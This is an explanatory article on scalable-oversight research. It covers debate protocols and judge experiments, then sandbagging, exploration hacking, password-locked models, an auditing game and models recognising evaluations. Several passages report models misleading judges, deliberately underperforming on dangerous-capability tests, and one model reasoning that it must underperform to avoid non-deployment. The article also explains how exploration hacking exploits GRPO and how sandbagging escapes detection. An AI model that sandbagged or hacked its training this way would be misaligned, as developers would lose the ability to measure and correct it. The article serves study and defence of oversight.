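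The researchers proved that the honest side can always win such a debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. As the argument gets longer, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length, and the number of human judgements stays the same.

That version assumes that people always answer the same question the same way. Another version allows for disagreement. Suppose a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the proponent wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. An honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

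The version with disagreement also requires that small changes in people's judgements don't change the final result much. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to such changes. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take millions of judgements even when the sensitivity is low. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't provide a practical procedure.

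A larger obstacle is that the proponent has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. For a large software change, the model might have to document how and why every piece of code works. Debaters could avoid this by dividing the computation into subproblems and exploring only some of them, but then obfuscated arguments could return.

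### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to short debates but give the opponent an easier task. It no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate between the prover, which makes the argument, and the estimator goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
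2. The prover breaks the argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly identifies the direction of that error, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. It can also gain points if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next.

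Suppose the prover divides the false 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each of those into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. The estimator can tell that one step is false but not which one. It labels the conclusion false and assigns each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true. It then assigns 99% to each smaller part of whichever part the prover picks, and 99.9% to each of the final steps.

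The prover can't find the false step either. If it says that 99.9% is too low, it is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 points each time, but it loses 0.999 points the one time it is wrong, so on average it gains nothing. When neither side can locate the error, the prover loses, whereas in the older form of debate the opponent loses.

The researchers proved that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep that prover's average gain very small. They also proved that an honest prover that knows the answer to every smaller claim can always come out ahead, but only if its argument is stable.

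The word "comparable" leaves out a large factor. If the prover breaks each claim into q smaller ones, the estimator's work includes a factor of q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 128 for two smaller claims and about 10 billion for ten. In practice, the prover would therefore have to divide its argument into fewer parts at a time than in the example.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts leave only a small doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong. If a random 100 of them are wrong, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4.

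An argument that needs all ten of its parts is less stable. If each part has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. An honest prover's guaranteed gain shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of the debate. With three levels, the gain is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The estimator's work rises steeply as the gain it must detect shrinks.

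The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The researchers consider this erring on the side of safety. But it excludes many mathematical proofs and other long arguments in which every step matters. Like Barnes and Christiano, the researchers end up relying on arguments that can still hold despite some mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version has a new definition and a corrected proof by three of its six authors.

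In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles, which they say nobody had done before. The models had to answer questions about long texts. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative debates instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and argue that the small scale of the test isn't the only reason. However, the experiment started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result suggests that good incentives may not be enough, but it is weak evidence about what much more capable models would learn.

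### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The argument depends on four claims:

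1. Debate training has taught the models to play close to the best possible strategy.
2. When models play that well, they give wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system, because debate training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that error rate.

The obvious evidence for claim 1 is that more training no longer improves the models' scores. This is another null result, since training is a search for better strategies and it found none. But a model might avoid certain strategies so that training never rewards them (exploration hacking). For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its scores would then stop improving even though it could play better.

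Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze a debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't leaving much unexplored. The researchers list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees.

Claim 2 requires a form of debate that obfuscated arguments can't win. The researchers had prover-estimator debate in mind, though its corrected proof didn't exist yet. Claim 2 also requires judges without serious systematic errors. Occasional random mistakes should average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make every time.

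Claim 4 is needed because debate training limits how often the system is wrong but can't guarantee that any particular answer is right. The research system therefore works in an offline data centre for a limited period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out a report. The company resets the data centre before the next task. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in that time and 0.1% of them are wrong. That is about 10 errors, which is tolerable if serious damage would take at least 100 harmful actions. The researchers cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The argument would fail where a single wrong action could be catastrophic.

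The company holds several debates about whether the report itself contains false claims, and uses the report only if it passes all of them. But if the judge always falls for a certain type of false claim, a report containing that type of claim can pass every debate.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today. They offer the sketch mainly as a list of problems researchers still have to solve.

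### Does debate help real judges?

The theorems assume that the judge recognises a false step when someone points it out. In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel looked like.

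*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in ordinary language. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, the consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultation and 60% with no help.

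Judges in these debates had no other way to learn what was in the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and image understanding. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. It consistently beat judges who answered the question alone only when the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

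Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They used little-known scientific and technological developments, and made sure that about half of the judges started with the wrong general idea. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultation.

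| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, but 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily be due to chance. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant either.

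These figures give a rough idea of how much more likely an answer is to be right once it has survived a debate. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and judges are equally good at recognising right and wrong answers. If it wins a debate before judges who are right 88% of the time, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 6%. With judges who are right 57.6% of the time, that chance falls only to 24%.

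In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic decided for itself whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

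In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges also checked the solution much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. A critic can therefore weaken the search for flaws if the judge stops checking. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal gave no benefit beyond a single critique.

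### Training models to win

Debate is meant to be a training method, so it matters how judges' accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the most persuasive. Judges were right more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when unopposed consultants were, because the extra skill helped the consultants' wrong answers more than their right ones.

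*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar difference after training. Judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when models were trained to win debates, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported a larger test at Google DeepMind. A model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge never saw the answer key, but the researchers used it to measure accuracy. They compared three types of training:

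- When the model wrote solutions and the judge rated them, accuracy peaked at 72.6%. It then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising, because the model was learning to mislead the judge.
- When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer.
- When the model trained on the answer key, accuracy reached 77.3%.

The two-point gain is small, but delaying the decline may matter more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training. Google DeepMind's summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that a model trained alone learned to mislead the judge in every setup the team tried.

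The good result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Such a critic is like the red team in the earlier example that gets a harmful answer out of almost any model, and its wins are not evidence that the solution was wrong. The researchers think debate training probably produces such critics by default. The word limit prevents this, but it also keeps the critic from explaining complicated errors.

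Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with one by Wells and colleagues, who also trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In the latter study, the solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate training can therefore improve a model's answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable.

### When persuasion beats truth

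A debater might also win by exploiting the ways people misjudge arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, for example with unnecessary jargon or faulty logic.

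Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong, so a side that would otherwise have won half the time would win about 59% of the time. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation probably has a smaller effect. But training favours whatever works on the judge, and a model could find more effective tactics than the four tested here.

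The advantage of telling the truth may also shrink as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who were unsure of an answer were as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Language models also gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. No opponent challenged the models in these conversations, so the study doesn't show how easily another AI system could stop one from misleading people.

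Using several judges may help. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups cast weighted votes after a debate. No group method significantly improved the accuracy of language models. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with correct answers had reported more confidence. In more diverse panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

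## What if the model playing the adversary cannot or will not do its best?

An AI model that searches for a flaw can give up early and report that there is nothing to find. This happened when Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack on HAWK, to attack AES, the standard cipher.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts data by repeating the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Nobody has come close to breaking all ten rounds, so cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer. The best attack on seven rounds dated from 2013. It took about 2<sup>99</sup> steps, and the attacker first had to obtain the encryptions of 2<sup>105</sup> messages they had chosen.

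Anthropic built software that let the model propose ideas and test them, and asked it to improve on the best published attack. The first runs produced nothing, and Anthropic quotes the model's explanation that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence".

A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its instructions to call for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. In them, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to a different cipher, and to find something worth publishing.

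Within about a week the model had a better attack. The 2013 method builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce. The attacker guesses nine bytes of the key, uses each guess to strip off the outer rounds, and checks whether the resulting pattern is in the table. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes how the model improved this. It found a way to summarise a pattern so that the summary is the same whatever the value of one of those nine bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, so there are 256 times fewer guesses. At first, calculating the summaries took as much work as it saved, but the model found shortcuts for the calculation. The final attack takes between 2<sup>89.3</sup> and 2<sup>91.4</sup> steps, depending on how you count them, which makes it roughly 200 to 800 times faster than the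 old one.

The attack is still far too slow to run, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls it a modest improvement. But it shows that the first null result reflected how hard the model had tried, not how strong seven-round AES is. The model may have been right that there was nothing *easy* to find, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that no better attack existed.

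It is harder to tell how much the encouragement mattered, because the successful search also used a lot of computing. The model wrote a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at a cost of about $100,000, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the failed runs.

Suppose a model finds 90% of flaws when it tries its best, but does that in only one run out of ten and finds nothing in the others. Its chance of finding a given flaw is then 9%. If the chance that a flaw exists was 30% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 28%, whereas it would fall to 4% if the model always tried its best.

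Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so someone who refuses to accept a null result and keeps pushing will also have more false alarms to rule out. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct. They couldn't run it, so they proved some of the steps and ran the whole method on a miniature version of the cipher. The model's later attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, was easier to confirm. It breaks 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, so anyone can pick a random key and see if the attack recovers it.

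As far as anyone knows, Mythos wasn't hiding anything. It wrote that it had given up, and a person who read its report could see that it needed prompting to continue. A model that was failing on purpose would have no reason to disclose that it had given up.

### A stand-in for the model that developers fear

Developers worry that a future AI system might work against them, for example by sabotaging research. Some plan to rely on safeguards that would limit the damage if it did, and they test these safeguards with control evaluations. In these evaluations, a red team, either people or a model told to behave maliciously, tries to cause harm despite the safeguards. If it fails, the developers infer that a truly misaligned model would fail too. UK AISI lists the failure of a "well-incentivised red team" as a type of evidence that a safety case could use.

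Here the adversary in the test is only a stand-in for the one that matters, so the inference needs additional premises:

1. The stand-in is at least as able as the model the developers fear.
2. It knows at least as much about the safeguards and has at least as much freedom to act.
3. It tries as hard as it can.

AISI wants safety cases to state the environment, the safeguards and any limits on the red team, which would let outsiders check the second premise. A red team with one day and one attempt is a poor substitute for a system that will run for months.

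The third premise is harder to check, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose a stand-in makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. By the rule of three, its success rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. But if it really tried in only 50 of them, the bound on its success rate when it tries is 6%. If it tried in only ten, the bound is 26%, and if it never tried, there is no bound.

The obvious stand-in for a model is the model itself, since it has exactly the right abilities. However, Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a misaligned model has a reason to do badly at this job. Showing that it could mount a serious attack might lead its developers to watch it more closely or decide not to release it. This makes the test least reliable for misaligned models, which are the ones developers most need to test.

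A model can perform below its ability for several reasons, and they call for different remedies:

- **Poor elicitation.** The model isn't avoiding success, but the testers' prompts, tools or computing budget don't bring out its best work. The AES runs began this way.
- **Sandbagging.** The model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Encouragement won't help, because the model is already not doing what the testers ask.
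- **Exploration hacking.** The testers try to train the sandbagging away, but the model avoids the strategies they want to strengthen, so training never gets a chance to reward them.

### Underperformance on request

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could sandbag selectively. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and compared its answers with those it gave under neutral instructions. The model got questions wrong that it otherwise answered correctly. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), leading models could do this on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their general performance. An evaluator who saw the dangerous-knowledge and general scores would have concluded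 that the model was capable but harmless.

Models can also aim for a particular score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' accuracy on a broad academic exam, then told the models what accuracy to hit. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions sandbagged more readily.

These experiments show that models can sandbag when told to, but not that they would do so without being told. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes another study that came a little closer to showing this. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. It inferred that it should sandbag without being told to, although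 the researchers had supplied the goal and the threat.

Testers can sometimes detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from the answers alone. Psychologists test patients who may be faking memory loss by giving them a set of two-option questions. Someone who truly can't remember will get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer, so a score of ten would be strong evidence of sandbagging.

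When told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that in a pilot test, two of the options accounted for 58% of the answers from one small model, Llama-3-8B. Favouring certain positions is suspicious, as is avoiding correct answers, but a more capable model could do neither and simply answer as well as some weaker model would. Its score would then be above chance, and its mistakes would look ordinary.

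### Recovering a hidden ability

To find out whether testers can recover an ability that a model is hiding, researchers need a model that they know is hiding one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models as follows:

1. They took a capable model and collected good answers to a set of problems.
2. They had a much weaker model answer problems of the same kind.
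3. They trained the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.
4. They tried to get the good answers back without using the password.

The password shows how much ability the model still has, so the researchers could measure how much of it each method recovered.

When the model had to write a long answer, as in programming and mathematics, training it on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each one contains much less information. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered the hidden ability in the others.

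The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its real ability, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens what people can conclude from such a test.

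The researchers also tried training without examples, using only a score for each answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round, and they trained it on 64 of the best. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward.

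Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on password-locked models, including showing the model worked examples in its prompt, training it not to refuse requests, and training it on correct answers. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods that retrain the model were generally the most effective.

Redwood Research explains that a model trained on good examples should perform at least as well as the examples, or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is worse. If a chess program still plays worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' moves, it probably couldn't play that well before either. An exception is that a model may be unable to copy the way people do a task but still be able to do it in its own way. If the program now plays like a grandmaster, it may have been hiding a much greater ability, since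 it was trained only to match the grandmasters' moves.

### The auditing game

A password-locked model is a simple problem if the testers know that it is locked. In practice they would have to work out whether a model is sandbagging at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran to see how well people can do this. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other team, of three or four people, had to identify those two without flagging the other three.

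The first team had trained both sandbaggers to imitate a real but weaker model. It had also given some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could try different prompts and study the models' answers and internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

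| Model | Truth | Investigators' confidence that it sandbagged, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did not sandbag | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did not sandbag | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did not sandbag | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase the investigators had only Oak right. They wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, although it was the one that sandbagged most widely. They were 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was just a copy of a small model they had been given as a trustworthy reference, padded to look bigger. They had expected a bigger model to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. (The contest's scoring rules rewarded extreme answers, so they may have been less confident than these figures suggest.)

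A probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better than the investigators thought. It gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but they didn't trust it enough to act on them, partly because it also reacted to harmless quirks in other models.

In the second phase, the investigators exposed Cedar on several of the tests by training it on a single correct solution, which raised its scores sharply. They ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking tests. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. But the password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement may have been new learning rather than hidden ability. Training also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of science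 questions.

Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it had been there. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because they can train every model on a few good examples and then measure what it can do, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but it depends on having good examples from the test itself. Training on other tests exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but would not have exposed a model that sandbagged on only one test. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect.

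The contest involved one team of investigators, and the sandbaggers were versions of a single model, so we can't estimate a reliable detection rate from it. The team that trained the sandbaggers also taught them to sandbag directly, without reasoning about why. A model that reasoned about its plan in writing would probably be easier to catch, though one that adapted to the investigators' methods could be harder to catch.

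Sandbagging is especially serious when a model's job is to look for flaws. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models trained to scan code for security holes and report the easy ones but withhold the hard ones. If such a model reports 95% of easy holes and no hard ones, a clean report from it is good evidence that a program has no easy holes, but it doesn't help rule out hard ones. The model will still look competent to its supervisor, because a person or a weaker model can usually check only the easy holes.

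### When training on a score fails

Good examples are often unavailable because nobody can write out an expert solution to a problem that only the model can solve, and developers may want to know about those very abilities. They can still use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that score well. This makes sandbagging risky for the model, because whenever it slips and does well, training makes it more likely to do well again.

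For this to work, the score has to be reliable and the model has to slip. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. Each answer's influence on training is:

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

R<sub>i</sub> is the score of answer i. If one of eight answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, A is about 2.6 for the good answer and −0.4 for the others, so training moves the model strongly towards the good one. If all eight score 0, there is no difference to learn from, and the program sets A to zero. A model that deliberately avoids giving good answers can therefore train for a long time without improving.

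In exploration hacking, a model deliberately exploits this gap. Redwood Research argues that this is easiest when the model already knows a successful action that it would never take by accident, such as using an unpublished software vulnerability. If the model takes that action once in 10 million tries, a training run that samples a million tries has a 90% chance of never including it. Exploration hacking is harder when the model doesn't know what would work, because it may stumble on a good approach while trying to fail.

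Jang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to resist reinforcement learning in this way. It normally passed about 65% of the checks on programming problems, but only about 20% when there was a sign that it was in a safety test. The researchers then rewarded it for correct programs. A version trained only briefly to underperform recovered much of its ability. A more thoroughly trained version hardly improved in the test setting, while its performance elsewhere stayed high. In a similar experiment with biology questions and a search tool, the model improved in ordinary settings but got worse in the test setting, although the training rewarded correct answers in both.

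How the model underperformed affected how well it resisted training. One version tried to pick wrong answers to four-option biology questions, and training raised its accuracy from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%. Another followed a simple fixed rule unrelated to the question's content, and it didn't improve at all, even though it followed its strategy less reliably than the first version did. The fixed rule tends to produce the same answer on every try, which leaves no differences in score for training to act on. Models were less able to resist training on programming problems with several separate checks, because even bad answers to those problems earn different partial scores.

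A tester can't tell from a flat score whether a model has reached its limit or is staying below it. Jang and colleagues knew their model was underperforming because they had trained it to, and because the training that left its score flat improved an unmodified copy. There were other signs too. A second AI system could reliably distinguish the model from weaker ones that were doing their best, even from the final answers alone. Adding a little random noise to the model's weights temporarily improved its performance, which wouldn't normally happen if it were doing its best. And after ten steps of training on good examples, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 80% to 98%.

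These results look better for testers than those of the auditing game, where studying the answers mostly misled the investigators. The difference may come from how the researchers made the models. Jang and colleagues' programming model learned from examples written by a model told to underperform, while the sandbaggers in the main auditing game imitated a real weaker model. Taylor and colleagues also ran a trial game with simpler sandbaggers, which learned from instructions, and found those easier to catch. Nobody knows which type a naturally sandbagging model would resemble.

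Nor does a model have to be clever for unwanted behaviour to survive training. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues described a chain of five things that must all happen for reinforcement learning to remove such behaviour directly:

1. Training includes situations in which the model would underperform.
2. The model sometimes fails to underperform.
3. Its score changes when that happens.
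4. The training program turns the change in score into a change in the model.
5. That change carries over to other situations.

If 1% of the training questions are of the relevant kind, the model slips on 1% of those, and half of the slips raise its score, then only one try in 20,000 corrects anything. An unreliable judge or a coarse score can keep a slip from raising the score even if the model isn't trying to resist.

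Brown and colleagues found a failure at the fifth step in experiments with debate, which still lacks a way to show that models have explored sufficiently. They told models to sandbag on health questions. The models made many mistakes, lost points for sandbagging, and changed as a result. The sandbagging persisted because improvement on health questions stopped carrying over to other questions, and vice versa. Without the instruction to sandbag, improvement in either group helped with both. The models had not resisted training skilfully, yet a developer who watched the overall score might not have noticed the problem.

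*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a research agenda from the institute, suggests using a different, trusted model to measure exploration hacking. Researchers would sample many answers from the trusted model and measure how much better the best one is than a typical one. If this suggests that extra tries should bring a large improvement, but the model in training shows none, that model may be avoiding better answers.

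Today's models seem able to hack their exploration but seldom inclined to. Jang and colleagues told leading models about their training, gave them a motive to underperform, and suggested a way to do it. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When the researchers told models only that they were in training, most answered honestly or held back because the questions looked dangerous. The results were less reassuring when 12 models had to find information about their training in files. Another AI model judged 23.3% of their responses to be exploration hacking when the files were most informative, and 17.9% when they were least informative. Many models in these tests reasoned about their training but did not lower their performance, so the researchers think models mainly lack the inclination, not the ability.

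### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags only on tests has to know when it is being tested. In a control evaluation, the evaluators may tell it. Other tests put a model in a tempting situation and check whether it behaves badly, and these work only if the model believes the situation is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models a few questions about where each of 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use came from. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

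Scores also depend on elicitation. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models' scores by up to 0.08, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model. Their scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether models think about it unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

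Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who showed that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. High recognition scores alone therefore don't prove that a test's results are wrong.

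A clean result is harder to interpret if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well in 100 tests, but recognises 80 of them and would behave well in those regardless. Only the other 20 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour, with 95% confidence, is 14% instead of 3%. Testers don't know which 20 these are, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

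### People as attackers

A human red team largely avoids these problems. Its members know they are in a test, but they have no reason to make the safeguards look stronger than they are, and an employer can pay them more for succeeding. They may still get bored or run out of time, as people competing for small prizes do, but managers know how to deal with that.

The first premise, about ability, fails for people. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable than they are. The AES search shows how large the difference in effort can be, since no person could write a billion tokens of cryptanalysis in a week.

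People can use AI models to make up the difference, but then the result again depends on those models' effort. An older model that developers trust is a safer assistant, though less capable. Another option, which Redwood Research suggests, is to have several untrusted models explore the same task. Unless they all avoid the same strategies, one may reveal a strategy that developers can use to train the others. This is less useful if every model can tell which successes to avoid.

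People can also notice when a model hasn't tried, as Anthropic's researcher did with AES, and write examples of good work to train it on. Those examples can bring a sandbagging model up to about the level of the people who wrote them. To get its best work above that level, developers have to reward the model's own attempts, but it can still choose what to attempt.

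## How can one check that the adversary would have found a flaw?

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample that it knows contains the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the test isn't working, and the laboratory can't trust its other negative results either. Such a sample is a positive control. People who search for flaws can use one too, by giving the adversary systems that they know have a flaw and counting how often it finds the flaw. This measures detection power directly, and it exposes an adversary that isn't trying as well as one that isn't able. (The exception is a model that can tell planted flaws from real ones, since it could report the planted ones and keep quiet about the rest.)

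### Planted faults and altered programs

Software engineers have planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones testers miss. Suppose someone secretly adds 20 faults to a program, and testers find 16 of them along with 40 faults that were already there. The testers found 80% of the planted faults. If the real faults are equally easy to find, the 40 are also about 80% of all the real faults, so about 10 remain.

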